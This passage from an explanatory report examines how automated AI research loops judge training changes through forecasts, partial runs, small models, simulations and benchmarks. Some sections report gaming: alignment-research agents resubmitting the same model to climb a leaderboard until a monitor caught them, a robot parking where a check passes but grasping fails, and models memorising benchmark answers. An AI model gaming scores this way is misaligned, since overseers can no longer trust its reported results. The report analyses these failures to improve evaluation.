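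Accuracy on pairs can also overstate how useful a model's forecasts are, because a model can clearly beat chance on pairs and still often fail to pick the best program from a longer list. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, had models compare 18,438 pairs of complete machine-learning programs. The better of their two models, DeepSeek-V3.2, picked the winner 61.5% of the time. When it ranked longer lists, it put the best program first only 31% of the time, and its Spearman correlation was about 0.23. These figures are largely consistent. Kendall's correlation, another measure of rank agreement, is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, so a ranking that gets 61.5% of pairs right has a Kendall correlation of 0.23.

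Bansal and colleagues looked at the size of the changes as well as their order, measuring each change in standard deviations of the results on the same task. Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction for 82% of changes, but for changes that improved the score by two standard deviations, the average forecast was only about 1.2. The researchers conclude that the models systematically underestimate large changes.

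That is true, but it isn't necessarily a fault, because any forecaster with incomplete information should predict something closer to the average than the most extreme results turn out to be. The same figures imply that when Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, so by that standard its forecasts were slightly too bold. Shrinking every forecast by the same proportion wouldn't change the order of the candidates anyway.

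Individual wrong forecasts do more harm. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a plausible change that would make a dog-breed classifier worse. It proposed making the penalty on large parameters ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.3 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.0. A loop that ran only the changes forecast to help would never have tried this one, so it would never have recorded the result that could correct the mistake.

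Most of these studies ran each change once, so some of the "best" candidates may have had a lucky seed. For the 100-million-parameter text model, records reduced the average regret from 0.0028 to 0.0007 bits per byte, but the unchanged recipe's results varied by 0.0054 from seed to seed.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models forecast the results of 1,173 experiments, with access to the earlier results from the same search. It measured error in units of the typical change between one experiment and the next. Predicting that each experiment would match the previous score gave an error of 0.61. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best model closed about half of the gap between these two errors. Extending the trend since GPT-4 Turbo, they project that models will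 close 90% of it by October 2030.

### How far 2026 results go beyond those of 2025

In 2025 a model had to be fine-tuned on thousands of past results before it could forecast well. By 2026 general models had some skill without any preparation, and adding records to the prompt improved their forecasts. But the headline figures, 63.6% for Wen and colleagues and 0.774 for Wang, Liu and colleagues, don't measure that progress.

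The two studies' results can be put on roughly the same scale. If forecasts and gains have a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.506 means ordering about 68% of random pairs correctly, and 0.774 means about 79%. The tasks still differ too much for a direct comparison. Wen and colleagues compared whole methods, removed ties and marked inconsistent answers as wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared edits to one recipe and asked for numbers, which always produce a consistent order. They also had newer models and, for the higher figure, records from the system being tested. Running a 2026 model on the 33 unpublished pairs would be a fairer comparison, but so few pairs could reveal only a large improvement.

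The studies also differ in their forecasters' prior knowledge. Wen and colleagues kept later papers out of both the training data and the search results. Bansal and colleagues used past public competitions, so their forecasters may have read about what worked in them. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran their own experiments, so their forecasters couldn't have memorised the results, but they had presumably read plenty about the techniques involved. That knowledge is a legitimate advantage for familiar changes but probably helps less with a new idea.

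The 2026 results also don't show that records from small models can predict what will work in large ones, because the tests of transfer between set-ups used only the five small text models. The largest model in the collection, with 7 billion parameters, had the lowest correlation with records (0.62), and the forecasts missed its programming score by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But it had the fewest records, so its size may not be the reason.

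### Choosing what to run

A forecast that only decides which changes to run can be less reliable than one that decides which changes to promote. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this use of forecasts on 20 research tasks. At each step, their agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a model compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament. Only the winner ran. They used comparisons because they had first tried forecasting scores directly and found the forecasts unreliable.

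The forecasts raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. Running all 15 candidates every time and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, so the forecasts achieved about two-fifths of the possible improvement. With the forecasts, the agent also took about 15 hours to reach the score it usually reached in 24. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the candidates and compared them, which might have biased the comparisons towards certain kinds of idea. Bansal and colleagues tested whether models are too optimistic about their own proposals, a related bias, and found no sign of it in their data.

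The number of runs a filter saves depends on how rare good changes are. Suppose again that 40 of 1,000 proposals are real improvements, and that a forecaster is right about the direction of 82% of the good ones and 82% of the rest. (The 82% is generous, since Bansal and colleagues asked for harmful changes half the time, and small changes were harder to predict.) The forecaster would pass 33 of the good proposals and 173 of the others, so the loop would need 206 runs instead of 1,000 and would lose only seven improvements. If the loop promoted all 206 without running them, about five out of six would not be real improvements.

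## Partial runs, small models and simulations as stand-ins for the real test

Proposals that pass a forecast still need a test, usually on a stand-in: the first part of the run, a smaller model, or a simulation of the setting where the system will work.

A stand-in needs to rank the candidate changes in the same order as the real test, but its scores don't have to match. A small model will normally have a higher loss than a large one, and this is harmless as long as the changes that work best on the small model also work best on the large one. The ranking has to include the current training setup, since even the best candidate may be worse than it.

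The ranking can change with scale, because some changes gain more from extra computing than others. Researchers often describe how loss falls as training uses more compute (the total amount of calculation) with a formula called a scaling law:

loss = E + A / C^α.

C is compute and E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. A scales the removable part of the loss, and α determines how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. In an invented example, change P has E = 2.0 and A = 1.0, and change Q has E = 1.9 and A = 1.3. For both, α is about 0.3, so the removable part halves each time compute grows tenfold.

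| Compute | Loss with change P | Loss with change Q | Better change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.200 | P |
| 10 | 2.500 | 2.550 | P |
| 100 | 2.250 | 2.225 | Q |
| 1,000 | 2.125 | 2.063 | Q |

A loop that tested both changes with 1 or 10 units of compute would keep P, although Q is better at 100 units and beyond. P's lead shrinks from 0.200 to 0.050 in the small runs, which hints at the reversal, but a loop that only checks which change is ahead will miss it.

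### The first part of a run

The beginning of the real run is a convenient stand-in because the training already done is kept if the run continues. Engineers routinely watch the early part of a loss curve and stop runs that look hopeless. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested whether language models can make the same judgment in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026).

Their benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 real training runs: 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good results), and 232 that individual users had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A forecaster saw the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the curve at eight later points. The researchers compared 11 language models with programs that only extrapolate curves and with predictors trained on past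 runs.

Each forecaster's skill score is 1 minus the ratio of its error to the error of assuming that the curve stays at its last visible value. A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached a skill score of 0.66. The best curve fitter, LC-PFN, reached 0.62 without any information about the experiment, so the extra information gave Sol only a small advantage. On the noisier reward curves, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve fitter. Without the description and code, Opus 5 scored 0.33, so they accounted for about a third of its lead.

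All the methods did much worse on the runs from individual users, where Opus 5 scored 0.31 and LC-PFN 0.07. Sparse records seem to be the main reason. Those users logged about 7 measurements in each stretch of training for which the well-documented projects logged 59. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the well-documented projects' records to the same density, even the best possible curve fitted in hindsight got worse, by almost enough to explain the whole gap.

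Skill only indirectly measures how useful a forecaster is to a loop. If a forecaster is too optimistic by the same amount about every run in a group, its skill falls but it still ranks the runs correctly. Across the language models, the correlation between skill and the compute their forecasts saved was only 0.23.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested rankings directly. They trained a 124-million-parameter model 72 times, varying the learning rate, the length of the final phase in which the learning rate falls, and whether a code change froze the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) partway through training. They used six seeds for each combination. The freeze came after the first 20% of training, where the visible curves ended, so the curves showed no trace of it. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point gave the right winner in 46% of the 36 pairs that differed in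 the code change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 read the description and picked the right winner in all 36.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because all 36 pairs test the same change, so a model that knew freezing the embeddings would hurt could get every pair right. The effect on loss was also large, at 0.116. In one of the group's experiments, runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 0.006. Since the curves showed nothing, the models must have relied on the description, as they would in a forecast without a run. The experiment is better evidence of the limits of partial runs, which can't rank changes that take effect later.

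Keeping the learning rate high for longer, one of the large model's three proposals in the opening example, is a change of this kind. Loss usually drops quickly once the learning rate starts to fall, so a run that delays the fall can look worse halfway through and still finish ahead. In the 33 pairs of runs that differed in the length of this final phase, when the learning rate falls, picking the current leader was right 45% of the time, while Opus 5, which was told how the runs differed, was right 73% of the time.

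A second test used ten sets of pretraining runs from Tea Leaves, 85 runs in all. If a loop trains n runs for 20% of their length and then continues only m of them, it uses a fraction 0.2 + 0.8 × m/n of the compute needed to finish all n, or 28% when it continues one run out of ten. Continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to finish best gave a final loss very close to the best in the set, on average within 1% of the gap between the best and worst runs. Continuing the runs that were ahead at that point did as well only when a quarter of the runs were kept in one project and half in the other. The forecasts therefore saved 33.5% and 42.6% of the compute that this simpler rule needed, but they saved none on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

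No method could reliably tell that a run was going to fail. The researchers mixed 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. Shortly before a failure, with 2% of the planned training still to go until it happened, the best language models rated the failing run as more at risk than a healthy one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures. (A simple threshold did better, but it used the same quantity that had defined many of the failures in the first place.)

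Seeing similar earlier runs improved the models' forecasts more than using tools did. Adding the three most similar runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves by 39%, which fits the earlier finding that records of past experiments matter more than the choice of forecaster. Letting the models use Python and search the literature cost 2 to 18 times as much and changed their skill by at most 0.11.

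Final scores were harder to forecast from partial runs of research agents. Watching one agent for up to a fifth of its time gave no better forecast than assuming it would make no further progress. But when GPT-5.6 Sol was given the early progress of several agents on each task, its ranking of the tasks by how much improvement was still to come had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking. Such a ranking could help choose which tasks a loop should run next, but not which agent to keep.

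### Small models

Even a fifth of a run can be too expensive when the model is large, so laboratories test the change on smaller models instead. They either compare candidates at one small size or fit a scaling law to results from several small sizes and extrapolate to the large one.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often results from small models identify the better pretraining dataset for a larger one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 versions of a dataset, with three random seeds each. The versions differed in their sources and in how strictly duplicates and poor text were removed. For every pair of versions, they checked whether the one that did better with small models also gave the 1-billion-parameter model with the higher average score on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. They call the share of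 pairs where it did decision accuracy.

Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, and training compute grows with parameters times tokens, so a run at that size uses only about 2% as much compute as a run with 1 billion parameters. But 25 datasets make 300 pairs, so the small models still got about 60 wrong.

Scaling laws could in principle correct some of those mistakes because, unlike a comparison at a single size, they can predict that one dataset will overtake another, as change Q overtakes P in the table above. But Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none led to better decisions than single-size comparisons for the same compute. The fitted curves often crossed, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise. Fitting a curve also means estimating several numbers from a few noisy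 results, which probably cancels out much of the advantage.

The choice of score made a large difference. Accuracy gives a model credit only when it finds the correct answer most probable. On two sets of programming problems, small models did so badly that their accuracy was almost useless for telling which dataset was better. The probability they gave to the correct solution still rose with better data, and using it as the score raised decision accuracy to about 80%. A good stand-in may therefore need a different score from the real test. The same change did not make small models reliable guides on two sets of mathematics problems.

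Some question sets were also much easier to predict than others. On an easy set of science questions, small models could identify the better dataset with a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the full-size run. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, almost nothing short of the full-size run helped. The real test is noisy too. When the 1-billion-parameter model was trained repeatedly on the same data, its scores could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks.

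A small-scale comparison can also mislead when every candidate is trained with identical settings. Researchers usually do this so that only the data differ, but different datasets work best at different learning rates, and a team training a large model will adjust the rate to suit the data it has chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a well-known dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original gave the better 125-million-parameter model at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate.

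Their explanation starts from a single step of training. If η is the learning rate, the step reduces the loss on held-out text by approximately

a × η − b × η².

The number a measures how closely the training step from a dataset aligns with the direction that would reduce the held-out loss, and b measures how much overshooting offsets that reduction. Suppose one dataset has a = 2 and b = 10, and another has a = 1.5 and b = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first reduces the loss more (0.019 versus 0.015), but at 0.1 the second does (0.13 versus 0.10).

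At very low learning rates the overshooting term almost disappears, so Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a rate far below the usual one. They tested this on 23 datasets, comparing small models with 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. With a learning rate 30 times lower than usual, the small and large models' rankings of the datasets had a Spearman correlation above 0.95, while the usual rate put many datasets in the wrong order. The low rate makes the small models much worse, but this doesn't matter because they serve only to rank the datasets.

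Wang and colleagues' proof that the remedy works covers only a simplified kind of network, as the network becomes very wide, and their experiments stop at 1 billion parameters. The remedy also applies only to choices of data. A small model trained at a tiny learning rate can't show whether a different learning-rate schedule is better, and it may be little help in judging a new optimizer. A loop that considers all three kinds of change would need a different stand-in for each.

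Their result also affects how to read the 80% in DataDecide. For both small and large models, Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by model size and used the same rate for every dataset. The 80% therefore measures how well a ranking from untuned small models predicts a ranking from untuned large ones. Agreement with a ranking from tuned large models could be lower.

Both studies stopped at 1 billion parameters, so neither shows that small models can guide choices for the largest current systems. Testing on a model close in size to the target can also give the wrong answer, as it did with the Muon variant that failed on Nanochat.

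### Go programs that test themselves against themselves

In a simulation, the candidate performs its task entirely in software. Board games are the simplest case, and a Go program was an early example of automatic promotion. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned only from games against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search through possible continuations improved those suggestions. The network then trained on the results.

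After every 25,000 games of this kind, the program tested whether the newly trained network should replace the old one. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the two played 400 games, and the new network took over only if it took more than 55% of the wins.

If each game is independent and has a winner, a network exactly as good as the old one wins 200 of the 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. It is falsely promoted if it wins more than 220, which is just over two standard deviations above the average and happens about 2% of the time.

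KataGo, a later open-source program, had an easier rule. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a test in which the new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games. The same calculation gives the chance of promotion under both rules.

| Chance that the new network wins a game | Promotion with more than 220 wins in 400 | Promotion with at least 100 wins in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | almost never | 9% |
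| 50% | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | 98% | almost always |

The strict rule almost never promotes a worse network, but it also rejects about nine out of ten small improvements. The easier rule accepts most of those improvements, but it also promotes more than half of the networks that are no better. That mistake does little harm, because a network of equal strength can keep learning just as well.

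Both rules control chance error but do nothing about errors that more games would repeat. After KataGo became far stronger than any human player, other researchers trained a program solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that this program won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that hardly searched ahead, and 973 of 1,000 against a version that used 4,096 search steps per move. It won by leading KataGo into a position with a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo failed to protect.

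KataGo's developers then added examples of the attack to its training. Against a network from May 2023, the old adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo hardly searched, and none of 400 when it searched more. Anyone testing with only the known attack would have concluded that the weakness was gone. But after more training, the adversary could beat the new network too, with the ring in a different part of the board. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that after KataGo had trained on still more examples, another adversary won 56% of its games against it, even though KataGo used 65,536 search steps for each move.

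Self-play had tested KataGo only against opponents that played similarly. When the old and new networks both misjudge rings of stones, neither tends to create one, so such positions rarely come up and neither network learns to handle them. A million games between the two would have measured their relative strength very precisely without revealing the weakness. The promotions weren't necessarily wrong, since each new network could be a real improvement against ordinary opponents, but they were evidence only of strength against those opponents.

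How much this matters depends on who will use the program. Someone who wants a strong practice partner may never meet a ring attack, but when people are actively looking for a system's weaknesses, rare positions matter much more than their frequency in ordinary games suggests.

### A robot that kept improving and never succeeded

The world a robot works in is much harder to put into software. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents tried to improve the programs of a simulated household robot. The robot had to move mustard and mayonnaise from a kitchen counter to the top shelf of a fridge, a task of about fifteen steps. The agents studied its failures, rewrote its skills, and found and installed other models for it to use. They ran for 123 rounds over several weeks, first with GPT-5.6 Sol and later with GPT-6 Astra.

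Each change to a skill had to pass several tests. The system replayed the recorded failure with the change in place, then compared the old and new versions in fresh scenes and on a separate task that the agent had never seen. Dozens of changes passed, but the robot never completed the fridge task. In an easier task, it sometimes got an object into the sink, but mostly by accidentally dropping it there.

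This failure wasn't caused by a difference between simulation and reality, since Wang measured success on the fridge task in the same simulator. The tests of single skills were stand-ins for the whole task, and they were poor ones for reasons that a short calculation makes clear. If a task is a chain of steps, then improving one of them raises the chance of success by

chance of reaching the step × improvement in the step × chance of completing the rest.

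Suppose the robot reaches the grasping step in 5% of its attempts, and after a successful grasp it completes the remaining steps 20% of the time. A change that raises the success rate of the grasp from 40% to 60% greatly improves that skill, but it raises the success rate of the whole task by only 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice in a few trials.

Similarly, more than half of the attempts at the fridge task in the experiment failed at the first step, and almost none got past the fourth. In round 118, an improved grasp repeatedly beat the old one in previously unseen scenes, but the next five rounds had no successes. The early failures also weakened the tests, because most trials of a new grasp ended before the robot tried to grasp anything.

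Wang found other faults in the tests:

- A change had to fix at least 60% of the recorded failures of its kind. Usually there were only one or two, so a change that fixed one of two failed automatically.
- When the old version already succeeded in all the fresh scenes, the required improvement was zero. About two dozen changes got through on the strength of replays that the agent had already studied.
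- When the old and new versions gave different results in a fresh scene, repeating the trial often removed the difference. Nearly half of these differences did not reappear.
- To decide whether the robot could reach an object, the test checked whether the object lay inside a sphere around the base of its arm. The robot learned to park so that the object was exactly on the surface of the sphere, from where it couldn't grasp anything.

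People made 113 repairs to the tests and the surrounding software, about two for each of the agents' accepted changes. Even so, the robot failed in the same places in each of the last twenty rounds. It couldn't identify the top shelf in three of the four scenes, and it couldn't grasp in the fourth. The agents had written about three thousand lines of geometric rules for finding the shelf. In a small check, an existing vision-language model found it in all four recorded camera views. The agents had no easy way to replace one kind of model with another, and when they did install such models, the robot's programs never called them.

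This was a single run, and both the models and the tests changed during it. It shows several ways that changes that don't help can pass a test, but not how common these are. *JustRUA* (2026) reports a milder version of the same result from another robot simulation. An agent wrote new operations for a robot and revised them over five rounds. Afterwards, the score on the tasks it had practised was 36.4, compared with 35.4 during the practice. On the evaluation tasks, the robot did no better than without the new operations.

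Better tests can produce better results. Wang points to ENPIRE, a project in which coding agents improved real robots until the robots succeeded almost every time at tasks that require dexterity. Its designers had built a separate component that reset the objects after each attempt and checked the result. The robots practised on the real task, so no simulation had to predict their performance.

### When the simulation is the task

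A game of Go played on a computer is a real game of Go, because the rules are complete and nothing outside them affects who wins. Likewise, when the task is to make a piece of code run faster, timing it on the machine that will run it is a real test. These tests don't rely on a model of the world that could be wrong. They can still use the wrong sample, as the ring attacks show, by leaving out opponents or inputs that the candidate will meet later.

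A simulated kitchen can be wrong about how objects slide, what the cameras see or when a grasp counts as successful, because someone had to specify each of these. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, note that a simulator may also leave out gripper wear, calibration drift and the fact that reinstalling the old software doesn't repair a broken object. Real trials can be misjudged too, since an automatic check for a successful grasp can miss anything its sensors don't detect.

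Simulated users are models in the same sense. A language model can play a customer who wants a refund, and a loop could test a new assistant on thousands of such conversations overnight. If the simulated customers are more patient or clearer than real ones, the loop may promote an assistant that does badly with real customers. If the same model plays both the customer and the assistant, the two may also share blind spots, much like the old and new Go networks. A simulated workplace adds assumptions about which tasks come up and how serious a mistake is.

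An experiment can show whether such a simulation is good enough. Magnusson and colleagues trained both small and large models and counted how often the dataset that was better for the small models was also better for the large ones. A company could similarly rank a few assistants with simulated users, then with real ones, and compare the rankings. The result would hold for assistants similar to those tested, so the company would have to repeat the comparison as the candidates changed.

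## Fixed benchmarks: what an objective score can and cannot show

Once a loop has trained a candidate, it can score it on a fixed benchmark, which gives every candidate the same tasks and grades them by the same rule. The score doesn't depend on how confident the proposer was that the change would help. A judge model, however, may apply a different standard each time and may share the proposer's mistaken beliefs.

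People still have to choose the tasks and write the scoring rule, so the score is objective only once those choices are in place.

### Loops that run on a score

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models write programs and an automatic evaluator's scores determine which ones to build on. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and the evaluator, which is code that scores a program's results. The language models then write variations on the better programs found so far. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct programs near the top of the ranking go back into the database that supplies the next starting points.

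AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation in Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up about 5% of the training time. The improvement is unusually easy to test because the new code has to compute the same thing as the old code, its speed can be measured directly, and any time it saves shortens training. A change to what the model learns is much harder to score.

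Even when the goal is clear, writing the evaluator can take longer than running the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve uses scores to decide which programs survive. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses them more loosely. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent rewrites that code but never changes the model itself. Each round has four steps:

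1. The loop picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent.
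4. Promising agents get more tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, an agent could go on to 60 tasks and then, if it solved over 40% and ranked in the top two, to 200.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% at the start. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their parents. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both, so it can be worth keeping a lower-scoring candidate, provided that nobody has to use it yet.

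Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, built a simpler loop called autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model. After each five-minute training run, the agent keeps the edit only if the loss on held-out text has fallen (Garry's List, *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*). *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of just under 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster.

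The test on a larger model is useful because the search had not used that model. But it produced one figure for 20 changes together, so some of them may have had no effect or even done harm. Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, older methods that also search for better training settings by trial and error. He replied that those methods were far weaker because they lacked a language model that could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. The two approaches differ in the proposer, but their evaluators work the same way.

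### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes the closest case so far of models choosing training changes by score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten bad behaviours and had agents look for ways to train them out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and making claims that a source doesn't support.

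Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but not the questions. For each benchmark, the program calculated

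share of the gap closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

A model that went from 60% to 80% would therefore have closed half of the gap to 100%. To combine k benchmarks, the program took the geometric mean of these shares, which is the k-th root of their product. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.62 but a geometric mean of 0.34, and if any benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero. This makes it hard to win by fitting one benchmark. The program also rejected any model that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

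The agents raised the combined score on all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

They then picked, for each failure, the leading method with the best score on the hidden benchmark and tested it in two more ways. The chosen methods still improved the hidden-benchmark score on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all comparisons using Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke such behaviour. Petri is the better audit of the two because it played no part in choosing the methods.

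For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas. The researchers could not test or revise their proposals, and under the geometric mean a proposal scores zero if any one benchmark doesn't improve. An agent that got a zero could see which benchmark hadn't improved and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. They treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. A fairer comparison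 would give the researchers the same evaluator and the same number of attempts as the agents.

In another experiment, the agents had to start from a human proposal in 30 runs. They did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own starting point. The starting idea apparently made little difference when scoring was fast and used few resources.

In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on Petri's measure of good behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training for safe behaviour. This doesn't show that 2,400 training examples can nearly replace the full process, because the trial covered only the ten chosen failures. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for Petri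 in this trial, so Petri no longer served as an audit.

Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and they picked failures that benchmarks can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to check, so automated work on them could contain errors that neither people nor agents notice.

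### How much of a difference is chance

Some of Chen and colleagues' agents got higher scores by submitting the same model again. A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and 26 of them were resubmissions of this kind. One resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard because scores contain chance error even when the tasks and the scoring rule are fixed.

If a system solves a share p of n pass/fail tasks, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is

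√(p × (1 − p) / n).

With 500 tasks and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. This formula treats the tasks as a random sample of all the tasks that matter. Benchmark tasks are rarely chosen at random, so the true error is often larger.

A promotion depends on the difference between two scores. If the candidate and incumbent each get their own 500 tasks, that difference has a standard error of √2 × 2.2, or about 3.1 points. Giving both the same tasks makes the comparison much more precise, because a set that happens to be hard lowers both scores. Only tasks that one system passes and the other fails then affect the difference. If these make up a share q of the n tasks and the two scores are close, the standard error of the difference is about √(q / n). When the systems differ on 10% of 500 tasks, that is 1.4 points.

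Suppose the two systems disagree on 50 tasks, with the candidate solving 33 and the incumbent 17. The measured gain is 16 tasks, or 3.2 points. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 50 tosses give 33 or more heads less than 2% of the time. If the systems had been tested on different tasks, the same 3.2-point gain would be about one standard error, which is weak evidence.

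The comparison so far covers only two particular trained models. To judge the training change behind the candidate, a loop also has to account for variation between random seeds. If that variation gives each system's success rate a standard deviation of 2 points, the upper end of what Magnusson and colleagues saw on most tasks, it adds 2² + 2² = 8 to the squared standard error of the difference.

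| Comparison on 500 tasks | Standard error | Gain equal to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each system | 3.1 points | 6.2 points |
| Same tasks, 10% disagreement | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Same tasks, plus seed variation of 2 points in each system | 3.2 points | 6.3 points |

In this example, seed variation cancels the whole advantage of testing the versions on the same tasks. Adding more tasks would not help much, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 2.8 points. Only training each version several times reduces that remaining error.

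Small test sets are a serious problem for self-improvement loops that need quick evaluations. On Polyglot, a programming benchmark in several languages, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full set. A score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of almost 7 points, so chance in the choice of tasks could explain the drop. Picking the highest-scoring of many agents probably contributed too. The score on the full set still rose substantially, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

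Chance error also weakens tests meant to catch harm. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only when the 95% confidence interval for a general ability lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 500 questions and scores near 60%, each interval would extend about 4.3 points either way. A model could then lose 8 points in mathematics and still pass. To rule out a loss of 2 points, a loop would have to accept a method only when there is evidence that any loss is smaller than that, which takes many more questions.

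### Faulty tasks

More tasks and seeds make a score more repeatable, but they can't correct a test that marks right answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well models program. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a description of a real bug and the code from before the fix. The model's solution passes if it satisfies tests the model can't see. Three software engineers had reviewed every task in advance.

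OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not requested.

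Faulty tasks distort a benchmark's ranking when some candidates pass them for the wrong reason. A faulty task that no candidate can pass lowers every score equally, so the ranking doesn't change. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced it. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which shows that they had been trained on those tasks.

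This could mislead a loop judging the second proposal from the start of the report, which added more program code to the training data. If the added code included the repaired versions of these programs, the score could rise because the candidate remembered the answers. The loop would promote the candidate, and users with new bugs would see less of the improvement.

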